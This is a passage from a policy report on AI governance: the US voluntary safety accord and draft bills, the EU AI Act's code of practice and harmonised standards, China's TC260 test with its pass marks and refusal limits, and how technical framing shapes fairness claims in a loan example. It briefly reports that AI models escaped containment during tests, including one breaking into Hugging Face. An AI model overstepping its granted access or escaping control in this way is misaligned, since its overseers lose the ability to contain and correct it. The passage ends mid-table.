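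The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", to hire an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and to have a board committee read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a board of about ten people to oversee it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The text leaves open whether the steps will later become law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the day that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion".

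The criteria for an outside audit determine what it checks, so it matters who wrote them. A company's financial auditor is also a private firm that the company pays, but it works from accounting rules that neither of them wrote, and a public oversight board inspects the auditors of listed companies. Under the accord, the auditor assesses the controls that the company has chosen. A developer whose only control on biological risk was a weak filter could receive a clean report if the filter worked as designed.

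The missing criteria could come from CAISI's methods or from the companies themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, already publishes papers on safety testing, and it would take little more to create an industry standards body. The argument for one is that companies know their unreleased models better than any government does and can revise a method in weeks. FINRA, a private body, plays a similar role for American stockbrokers by writing and enforcing their rules. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, must approve most of those rules, and an AI body would have no such regulator above it.

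Two weeks before the accord, a coalition of campaign groups had urged the Senate to reject this kind of self-regulation. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies" and for compulsory independent audits. Their strongest evidence was the summer's incidents, in which companies lost control of unreleased models. The groups complained that the companies had not been fully open about these cases. A standards body run by the same companies would have to rely on their accounts of what went wrong.

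On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner promised to keep pushing the bill. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) described House Speaker Mike Johnson as offering "steady hands" but no legislation.

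A separate bill that Warner introduced in July shows more clearly what role NIST might have in a compulsory system. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), it would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board based at NIST. Developers would have to give their model weights to the National Security Agency, the signals intelligence service, at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. Weights are the files that make up a trained model, so the agency would have far deeper access than CAISI gets by agreement.

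The bill's definition of a frontier model would also create work for people who write testing methods. The text from Senator Warner's office (2026) defines it as a model that shows, or that someone could modify to show, "high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously endanger security or public health. Someone would have to decide what counts as high, and an uplift study is one of the few ways to measure that performance. But the models themselves would go to an intelligence agency. An intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, also chairs the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). If intelligence agencies end up testing dangerous models, outsiders may never see the most important methods.

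A bipartisan House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would establish CAISSI in statute and have it write voluntary guidelines, according to Representative Obernolte's office. CAISSI would also certify the private organisations that audit developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Auditors that need CAISSI's certificate would have strong reason to use its methods, so the guidelines could become close to compulsory in practice. However, the audits would cover only the draft's transparency requirements. An auditor could fault a developer for failing to publish its risk assessment, but would have less scope to criticise a published assessment that relied on 80 students and a weak comparison group.

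Neither of these bills is law, but the Justice Department already referred to the accord in its memo of 3 December, nine weeks after the signing. The comment period on CAISSI's uplift draft still had more than two months left at that point.

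## Codes and standards behind the EU AI Act

The EU's legislators adopted the AI Act in 2024, before its detailed rules existed. The Act called for those rules and set out what a company would gain by following them. It provides for a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and include the models behind chatbots. For high-risk AI systems, such as tools that rank job applicants, it relies on harmonised standards, technical standards that private European bodies write at the Commission's request.

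### Thirteen authors and a thousand commenters

Article 56 gave the AI Office until 2 May 2025 to have a code ready. In July 2024 the office invited applications from model developers, companies that build on their models, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. Nearly 1,000 participants had joined by the first meeting on 30 September.

The AI Office let developers comment on the code but not draft it. It picked the authors for their expertise and their independence from the companies, with some attention to gender and nationality, and divided them among four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna, chaired the group on risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on companies' internal governance. The computer scientist Nuria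 Oliver and the copyright scholar Alexander Peukert co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright. Eight vice-chairs brought the number of authors to 13, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. One vice-chair, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute.

Participants sent written comments on each draft and could speak at working group meetings. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which campaign groups criticised as privileged access. The criticism had some merit, but the chairs needed to know what a laboratory can realistically do before a release, and few people outside the laboratories could tell them.

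| Text | Date | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | An outline, with open questions for participants |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Much more detail, with performance indicators for many measures |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Most indicators gone; 2 commitments for all developers and 16 more for developers of the most advanced models |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Three separate chapters with 12 commitments, 10 of them only for the most advanced models |

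Dropping the indicators made the code easier to keep up to date, since a number that suits this year's models may be useless for next year's. It also left the AI Office with fewer things it could easily check.

In the third draft, the chairs also moved risks to fundamental rights, such as large-scale discrimination, to a list that developers need only consider. Several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected. In the final text, every signatory with an advanced model must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Other risks, including those to rights, are covered only by a general duty to look for them. Laboratories have better tests for cyberattacks than for discrimination, but manipulation is about as hard to measure as discrimination, so the quality of the tests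 alone doesn't explain why the drafters chose these four.

### What the chapters require

The chapters on transparency and copyright are open to every developer of a general-purpose model. The transparency chapter is largely a form for documenting the model, and the copyright chapter describes a policy for respecting copyright, including when a developer collects training data from the web. The chapter on safety and security concerns only the few developers whose models the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", meaning a risk of very large-scale harm.

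Such a developer first writes a framework describing how it will assess risks and at what point it would find one unacceptable. Before release, it tests the model, compares the results with its own limits and sends the AI Office a report. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. After release, it has between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm.

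The developer sets the limits itself, much as under California's SB 53, but in the EU the AI Office sees the developer's reasoning and can say that the reasoning is inadequate.

### What signing earns

Articles 53 and 55 allow a developer to rely on an approved code to show compliance with the Act until a harmonised standard covers the same obligations. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code was adequate for this purpose, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code, which it said would bring more predictability and less paperwork. It may also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

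A company that signs the code can still be fined for breaking the Act. In theory, a signatory could follow the whole code and still be in breach, though the Commission would find it awkward to punish a company for following a code it had called adequate.

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties for general-purpose models began, Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. The Commission's page later listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

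Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as ITPro reported. The code is longer than the article it interprets. Article 55 sets a handful of duties for the most advanced models, and the code turns them into ten commitments with many measures under each. But Meta still has to meet the duties in Article 55. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a company outside the code compare its own measures with the code and explain the gaps, and they warn that it may receive more requests for information. The code is therefore a benchmark for Meta too, but as a non-signatory Meta has no seat on the Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which discusses how to apply the text.

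The EU has since used a code for another part of the Act, on labelling AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations have signed it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### How the Commission has used the code

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. In June, the Council gave final approval to the "AI Omnibus" (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), a set of amendments that postponed other parts of the Act but left that date unchanged. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Agence Europe, *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*).

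The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool, with formal powers reserved for cases where those dialogues are not enough. These powers go as far as telling a company to withdraw a model from the market. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August sets out how the Commission obtains access to models, appoints independent experts and runs proceedings that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

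The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, read them as a sign that the office expects a company either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters another way (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that some developers received no questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies had to explain how they respect copyright, including those that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal requests.

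Virkkunen said the safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The code's safety chapter covers all three, so the AI Office could compare a signatory's answers with promises the signatory had already made, instead of arguing from the few lines of Article 55.

The first hard case concerns the summer's escapes, in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three other organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Members of the scientific panel supplied some of the questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* recorded in November that the companies had to describe every containment breach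 by a model, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed since. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open within the month or slip to January. The Commission would say only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these cases, because it exempts research and testing before release. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the safety chapter, which was meant to have signatories assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the companies signed the code to comply with the Act, and a voluntary code cannot extend the law. If the exemption covers the tests, breaking a promise about them is embarrassing but probably not punishable. The Commission's better argument is that a company already selling advanced models must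 also manage the risks in its laboratory, and that an escape is evidence of poor risk assessment. Stanciuc reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could count as such a failure.

Lawyers have started to read the code as if it were legislation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, under which a developer decides who inside the company answers for risk. It interprets the commitment by the ordinary meaning of its words, the surrounding text and related law, and its purpose. It then adds a checklist for assigning responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their owners, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. Compliance officers will probably use the checklist more often than the code, so the code now has a further layer of detail beneath it,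 although it was itself supposed to supply the detail.

In an open letter to EU leaders, the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The code specifies what the AI Office should ask for but does not provide that capacity.

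### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The EU has used harmonised standards for toys, lifts and machinery since the 1980s. Legislators write a general requirement, such as "a toy must not choke a child", and engineers write the tests. The AI Act applies the same method to high-risk systems. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, and a standard has to specify how a company measures accuracy and records the result.

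A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must presume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The company may choose another route, but it must then prove compliance itself. For some biometric systems, a company may assess its own product only if it has applied the standard in full. Otherwise, an outside body must assess it.

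The standards bodies cannot confer the presumption themselves. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews the finished standard against the Act and then publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette. This step avoids the problem that Texas and Montana created by referring to the latest version of a text. If the standards bodies revise a European standard, the new version has no legal effect until the Commission publishes a reference to it.

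| | Code of practice | Harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Experts whom the AI Office appoints | Committees of private standards bodies, at the Commission's request |
| What it covers in the AI Act so far | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
| Who approves it | The Commission and the AI Board | The Commission, through the Official Journal |
| What a company gains | A recognised way to show compliance, and more predictable enforcement | A presumption that it complies |

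### JTC 21 and its delays

In May 2023, a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC, whose members are 34 national standards bodies, gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Its experts often work for the companies that will have to follow the standards.

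The standards were due in August 2025. That April, Euronews (2025) reported that they would not be ready until 2026 and that the Commission might use temporary alternatives if it had to. The Act allows one such alternative, common specifications, which the Commission can write itself when the standards bodies fail to deliver.

Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, attributed the delay to the complexity of the subject, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for agreement in one of the largest European standards committees in memory. Some of the Act's requirements also had no international standard to start from. Hundreds of experts took part, and Smith described heated disputes among them over working methods and participation rules.

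In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures. They cut the number of stages before publication and gave the most delayed drafts to a small group to finish. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Consensus matters because a private committee is unelected, and its main justification for writing rules for everybody is that those affected could debate the text first.

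The delay in the standards also changed the law. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, but companies complained that they could not prepare without the standards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the rules only once the supporting texts were ready, with a final date in case they never were. The start date would then have depended partly on when a committee of engineers finished its work. The legislators chose fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, sixteen months later than planned, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

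The Commission still expected the first standards to appear in 2026, and its own review comes after that. A standard published at the end of that year would leave less than twelve months to complete the review, publish the reference and let companies adapt their products. JTC 21 is also drafting a guide to how its standards fit together, but following it will not give companies a presumption of conformity, according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*.

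### The Joint Research Centre

The Commission's own research institute, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), advises it on subjects from crop yields to nuclear safety. The JRC has a less prominent role in the AI Act than the Turing had in the ICO guidance, because it writes few of the rules and mostly assesses what others have drafted.

Shortly after the Act's adoption, the Joint Research Centre published a brief on the characteristics it expected harmonised standards to have. They should address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas existing international standards often address risks to the organisation. They should also deal with AI products and be precise enough to check. A company could therefore not expect a presumption of conformity merely for adopting the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and JTC 21 has drafted a separate European standard on quality management.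 The brief does not bind the committee, but the Commission decides whether a finished standard is good enough, so drafters have good reason to consult the requirements its own scientists set out.

The Commission does not always take the JRC's approach. In 2025 the JRC proposed deciding whether a modified model counts as a new one by comparing its behavior before and after the change. The decision matters because whoever makes a new model takes on the duties of a developer. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 instead used a computing threshold, which a company can check without testing the model. The JRC's method is closer to the law's purpose, since a small amount of extra training can make a model much more dangerous, but the Commission's is easier to enforce.

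### Public access to standards that are part of the law

European standards bodies sell their standards, so for years people often had to pay to find out what the law presumed to be safe. In 2018 two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards that support EU rules on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright and the lack of an overriding public interest, according to Verfassungsblog (2024). The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021, and the groups appealed.

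On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled for Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know in their case against the Commission (C-588/21 P). It noted that the Commission requests a harmonised standard, supervises the work and publishes the reference, and that companies that follow the standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The Court had already held in 2016 that such standards form part of EU law. Under the rule of law, people must be able to find out what the law requires, and someone who buys a toy may need the standard to check whether the toy complies. The Court concluded that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure and annulled the Commission's refusal to release the standards.

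The ruling did not decide whether copyright in the standards is valid. CEN and CENELEC seized on this and published *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) the same day. Their underlying objection is financial, because national standards bodies pay for much of their work by selling documents and fear that nobody will buy a text that the Commission has to hand over on request. ISO and IEC, the international bodies whose texts European committees often adopt, later challenged the Commission's release of standards in the General Court.

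The fear of losing sales income is reasonable, but it concerns who should pay for standards and doesn't explain why the public should have to buy parts of the law. Companies, universities or governments pay most of the experts who write the texts. If sales fell, the Commission could pay more towards the committees whose work it commissions. Public funding is possible, since American taxpayers fund NIST's frameworks, which anyone can download free.

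For AI, the ruling means that once a harmonised standard on data quality carries a presumption of conformity, a rejected job applicant can ask the Commission for the text and see which bias tests the law accepts. The ruling helps her much less while JTC 21 is still drafting the standard, which is when those tests are debated. One complainant has complained to the European Ombudsman about the openness of the process and the mix of experts on the committee. The Ombudsman investigates EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private associations, so the Ombudsman can examine only how the Commission deals with them.

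## Standards that Chinese AI services must pass

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which judges the service against a technical standard. Companies have less room to depart from this standard than in the EU, where a company that ignores a harmonised standard can still prove by other means that its product complies. State research institutes lead the drafting in a committee that the regulator oversees, and companies that will have to meet the standard help to write it.

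### Why the regulator needed a test

In April 2023, 132 days after the release of ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules that would make a provider legally responsible for everything its service generated. No developer can promise that a language model will never produce a forbidden sentence. Chinese experts published articles criticizing the draft and sent them to the regulator.

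The final Interim Measures for generative AI services came out in July 2023, 64 days after comments closed. They cover only services offered to the public, and they require "sufficient measures" against forbidden content instead of a perfect result. *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance* (Brussee, 2026) compared 25 of the CAC's drafts with their final versions and found that only one had changed more than the Interim Measures. Rules that more agencies signed tended to change more, and seven signed the Interim Measures. Brussee could not tell how much of the change came from public comments, since private talks may have continued during the consultation, but he thinks companies' pressure to stay competitive with the United States mattered.

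The compromise meant that somebody had to decide which measures were sufficient. The job went to TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity.

Article 17 of the Measures requires any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the assessment as one that providers must pass before release, although the Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record and sounds milder than a licence. Applications that merely call another provider's filed model need only register with a local office.

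By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice of filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Companies completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, against 446 in the whole of 2025. The notices leave out services that failed or gave up, so readers cannot calculate a pass rate from them.

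### TC260 and its drafters

The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a state institute, is TC260's secretariat, according to *TC260 Standards Week 2026* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. CESI is listed first among the drafters, and CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response team, is second. The footer of the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice shows that CNCERT/CC also runs the regulator's website.

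TC260 released the test on 29 February 2024 as a "technical document" numbered TC260-003. According to SESEC, a national standard would have needed an open call for drafters, and the committee chose the quicker form because companies urgently needed to know how to comply. No European company was among the main drafters. Foreign firms could ask questions in closed-door sessions, where a few objected, but they had to send formal comments by email.

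TC260 then invited drafters for a full national standard and put a draft out for comment until July 2024, according to *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024). The resulting standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The table lists the drafters of both texts, as named in two translations by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, both titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024 and 2026).

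| | Both texts | Only TC260-003 (2024) | Only GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State institutes, centres and laboratories | CESI; CNCERT/CC; Zhongguancun Laboratory; the cybersecurity review and certification centre (CCRC); the police ministry's Third Research Institute; State Information Center | CNCERT/CC's Beijing sub-centre; Shanghai AI Laboratory | National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center; Shanghai AI Innovation Center |
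| Universities and Chinese Academy of Sciences institutes | Zhejiang; Fudan; Tsinghua; Beihang; Shanghai Jiao Tong; China University of Political Science and Law; Institute of Software | Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications; Beijing Institute of Technology; Institute of Information Engineering | Peking; Henan University of Science and Technology; Institute of Automation |
| Companies | Baidu; Alibaba Cloud; Huawei Cloud; Ant; iFlytek; MiniMax (under an earlier name in 2024); Enflame; Topsec; Beike; Dongyue; China Mobile | Baichuan; SenseTime; Zhipu; DeepLang; Yunlu; China Unicom | DeepSeek; Kuaishou; Lenovo; Qihoo; Oppo; Sangfor; ModelBest; RealAI; LuxiTech; NetEase; 01.AI; China Telecom's security company |

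Companies made up 17 of the 35 drafting organisations in 2024 and 23 of the 41 in 2025. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, kept developers from drafting its code.

Companies had influenced Chinese AI rules before. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) listed "corporate thought leadership" among the influences on them. Brussee attributes the term "deep synthesis", on which the regulator's deepfake rules are based, to business lobbying.

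The standard became somewhat looser between its 2024 and 2025 versions. The 2024 version required a provider to act against a user who entered forbidden content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 version replaced those thresholds with "a certain number of times" and lets the provider set the limit. TC260 also moved most of the pass marks from the main text to an appendix headed "for reference".

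### What a service has to score

The test covers 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values" (8), discrimination (9), commercial violations such as copyright infringement (5), harm to other people's rights (7), and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine (2). An item of training data or an answer is acceptable if it contains none of the applicable risks. The main numbers are the same in both versions.

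| Part of the test | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items (in 2025, for each type of data, such as text or images) | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| List of forbidden keywords | 10,000 entries, updated weekly | None |
| Answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service must refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
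| Questions the service must not refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

Providers also have to reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

The test in the last row prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics at all. The questions for this test must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as gender and health.

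Suppose a service gives acceptable answers to 920 of 1,000 test questions but refuses 21 of 300 harmless questions. Its 92% score is above the 90% mark, but its 7% refusal rate is over the 5% limit. Under the 2025 assessment method, one missed result makes the model's output non-compliant. Under the 2024 document, the provider would have recorded that it "partially met" the requirements, described its plan for meeting them in full, and left the regulator to decide.

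Loosening the service's filter is the obvious fix, but the service will then answer some questions with forbidden content. It can give only 20 more bad answers and still pass the other test.

A sample of 300 is also fairly small. A service that refuses 7% of harmless questions overall would stay within the limit in about one sample in ten. Under the 2024 document, the provider wrote the question bank and could draw the sample and mark the answers itself, although three responsible managers had to sign the report (or fewer, if the legal representative held more than one of the roles).

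### Recommended on paper, required in practice

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard. China also has mandatory standards, such as the one for labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025 according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. A provider might argue that the refusal limits are optional both because the standard is only recommended and because the limits are in a reference appendix, but the 90% mark for answers is in the main text.

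That argument is unlikely to help a company that needs to file. Article 17 makes the assessment compulsory, and TC260 wrote the standard to support filing. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), an article on AI agents, lists GB/T 45654-2025 among the things providers must satisfy. The 2024 document let a provider use different measures if it could prove they were equally safe, but the provider still had to persuade the CAC before launch.

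Officials also run their own tests. According to Marketing-Interactive's summary of a 2024 Financial Times report, local CAC staff questioned each model, mostly about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping, and reviewed its training data. An employee of a Hangzhou company said that its model failed the first time for unknown reasons and passed after months of "guessing and adjusting". This suggests that the published numbers did not decide the outcome. If they had, the company would have known which one it missed.

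Because of that uncertainty, some agencies now prepare chatbots for the test much as tutors prepare students, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing's regulator has since started offering companies one-on-one guidance and has cut the average filing time to two months. These changes probably help companies, and the guidance also gives officials a say in how a model behaves well before they judge it.

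The system expanded in 2026. In July, *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reported that the first phase of a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. Rules for human-like AI services came into force the same month, and the first such service completed filing in September or October. According to the bulletin, the state planning agency wanted faster work on a general AI law. The State Council had put such a law in its 2023 legislative plan, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reported in October that China had not yet enacted it. Until it does, the detailed rules for chatbots rest largely on the CAC's interim measures and a recommended standard from TC260.

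### Political judgments with a pass mark

Exact pass marks make this test much easier to check than NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. An official who disputes a provider's 92% score can draw another 1,000 questions and count the acceptable answers. But someone still has to judge whether each answer is acceptable, and even specialists disagree about that.

The best evidence comes from *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models on 2,303 questions in Chinese. About 2,100 of the questions came from a suite by Fudan University and CESI, which both helped draft the standard. The rest were about China's constitution, and legal scholars helped write them. Three AI models marked the answers, and three legal experts independently judged 249 of them to check the marking. The experts' agreement with one another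 was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. That is respectable for a subjective task but low for a test with a fixed pass mark, because a service that scores near the 90% mark could pass with one expert and fail with another.

Claude 4.5 gave compliant answers 98.3% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 95.7% of the time, compared with 86.4% for a small, older DeepSeek model. Five of the 11 foreign models reached the threshold. Chinese models still did better on average in every category, with the widest lead on the constitution and socialist core values and the narrowest on commercial violations. Cui and colleagues found that some models scored well partly because they refused so many questions.

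The core values group includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to "the national image". TC260 is open about the political purpose, since the group's heading names socialist core values. But in the score, an answer that harms the national image counts as much as one that infringes a copyright. Because the political demand is part of a percentage, engineers can train a model to meet it like any other target, and managers can report progress on it.

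A chatbot that declined every question about modern Chinese history would break the limit on refusals, so it has to answer many of them without harming the national image. The 2024 document also told providers to guide models towards "positive" content. A company is therefore likely to train its model to give a favourable account of that history. Developers who helped to draft the standard could advise on how a model can meet the refusal limit, but the Interim Measures already required content to reflect core socialist values.

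Some legal scholars want changes, mostly to how the system runs. Cui and colleagues cite a 2025 article in *Science* in which ten authors called for Chinese AI regulation to be more "transparent, efficient, and workable". Two of their names, Linghan Zhang and Shaoqing Wu, also appear among the main drafters of GB/T 45654-2025.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* interprets the numerical thresholds as a sign that regulators are willing to impose safety standards based on what models can do. That seems too generous, because the thresholds measure what goes into a model and what it says, not how much it could help someone build a weapon. The 2024 document told providers to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or help create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these. The requirements in the 2025 standard omit this passage.

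## How technical wording decides what can be enforced

A Chinese official can cite a percentage limit to fail a chatbot for refusing too many harmless questions, but no percentage limit applies to helping someone build a weapon. Gaps like this come from technical framing, the practice of stating a legal or moral demand as something people can measure, document or test.

### Four steps from a demand to a file

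People who write standards regard translating legal demands into technical requirements as ordinary engineering work. The white paper *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes how Europe moves from "abstract values to engineering practice" through requirements, test methods and documents that an auditor can check. The translation takes four steps, and part of the original demand can be lost at each.

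An author first restates the demand as an attribute, a quality that a system can have or lack. "Treat applicants fairly" becomes "the system is free of harmful bias". This wording already leaves out the people who chose to use the system and the question of whether they should have used it.

Technical wording turns an attribute into a measure or a documented process. To write a measure, the author must pick one meaning of the attribute. A process, such as the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, avoids that choice, but a company can complete the process regardless of what it finds.

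Next, the company produces evidence, such as test results, logs or a signed policy. It usually keeps little beyond what the text names, and the test results apply only to the version it tested.

Finally, an inspector can ask for the evidence. The inspector needs staff who can read the file and a legal power to demand it. The people the rule protects usually have weaker rights to see the file than the inspector has.

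An author who knows that inspectors will want a document tends to pick an attribute that produces one.

### A refused loan

Suppose a British lender's software refuses a woman a loan without human involvement. She wants to know whether the refusal was fair. She may take "fair" to mean that the lender should treat her like similar applicants, judge her on things she can control, or ignore her ethnicity.

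The law treats the refused loan applicant's question as a request for an explanation. As the ICO interprets Article 22C, the lender must give her an individual account of the data and risk factors behind the decision. The ICO's 2026 draft guidance does not require the fairness explanation, one of the six types of explanation it set out in 2020, so she will learn why the software refused her but not whether it refused others like her.

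The explanation then becomes a list of influential features. For example, the software might start every applicant at 650 points and approve anyone who finishes on 600 or more. One applicant loses 35 points for her card balances, 20 for a recent move and 10 for her postcode, and gains 10 for her steady job, which leaves her on 595. The lender's letter names the two largest deductions, for her card balances and her move. The letter is accurate, but it omits the deduction for her postcode, which is the one most likely to be unlawful because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. Without that deduction, she would have scored 605 and been approved.

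A lender with a simple scoring system could list every deduction. A more complex model may combine hundreds of features, and the lender then has to estimate how much each one mattered. Different estimation methods can produce different lists of reasons for the same refusal.

The list goes into the lender's records with her data and her score. The ICO's draft recommends an audit trail but does not require one. If the lender stores only the two reasons in the letter, an inspector will not find the postcode deduction either, unless the lender can rerun the model as it was that day.

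A comparison with other applicants would come closer to answering her question, but the lender has to decide what to compare. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two ethnic groups apply, and 800 in the first group and 560 in the second would repay a loan. The lender approves 600 from the first group and 420 from the second, and all of them repay. The lender looks biased if we compare approval rates, which are 60% and 42%, but fair if we compare the share of creditworthy people approved, which is 75% in both groups. It could equalise the approval rates only by treating creditworthy people in the two groups differently or by lending to people who would not repay.

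*AI Regulation*, an essay for the George Washington Law Review, criticises proposals that promise safety, privacy, accuracy and freedom from bias together, because many such goals "cannot be jointly satisfied". The example shows that this is also true of two meanings of fairness. The second measure also requires the lender to guess, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Many British lenders do not record applicants' ethnicity, so they would have to estimate that too.

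In the EU, the wording of the AI Act could narrow the test further. *It's complicated* (2025), a paper on fairness and discrimination law, explains that if the Act demands discrimination testing only for the data that goes into a system, a standards committee cannot necessarily extend the test to the system's outputs. A lender could then show that its training data was balanced, even if its approvals were still unequal.

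The table sets out what the British applicant can enforce.

| What she wants | What she can enforce | What she cannot enforce |
|---|---|---|
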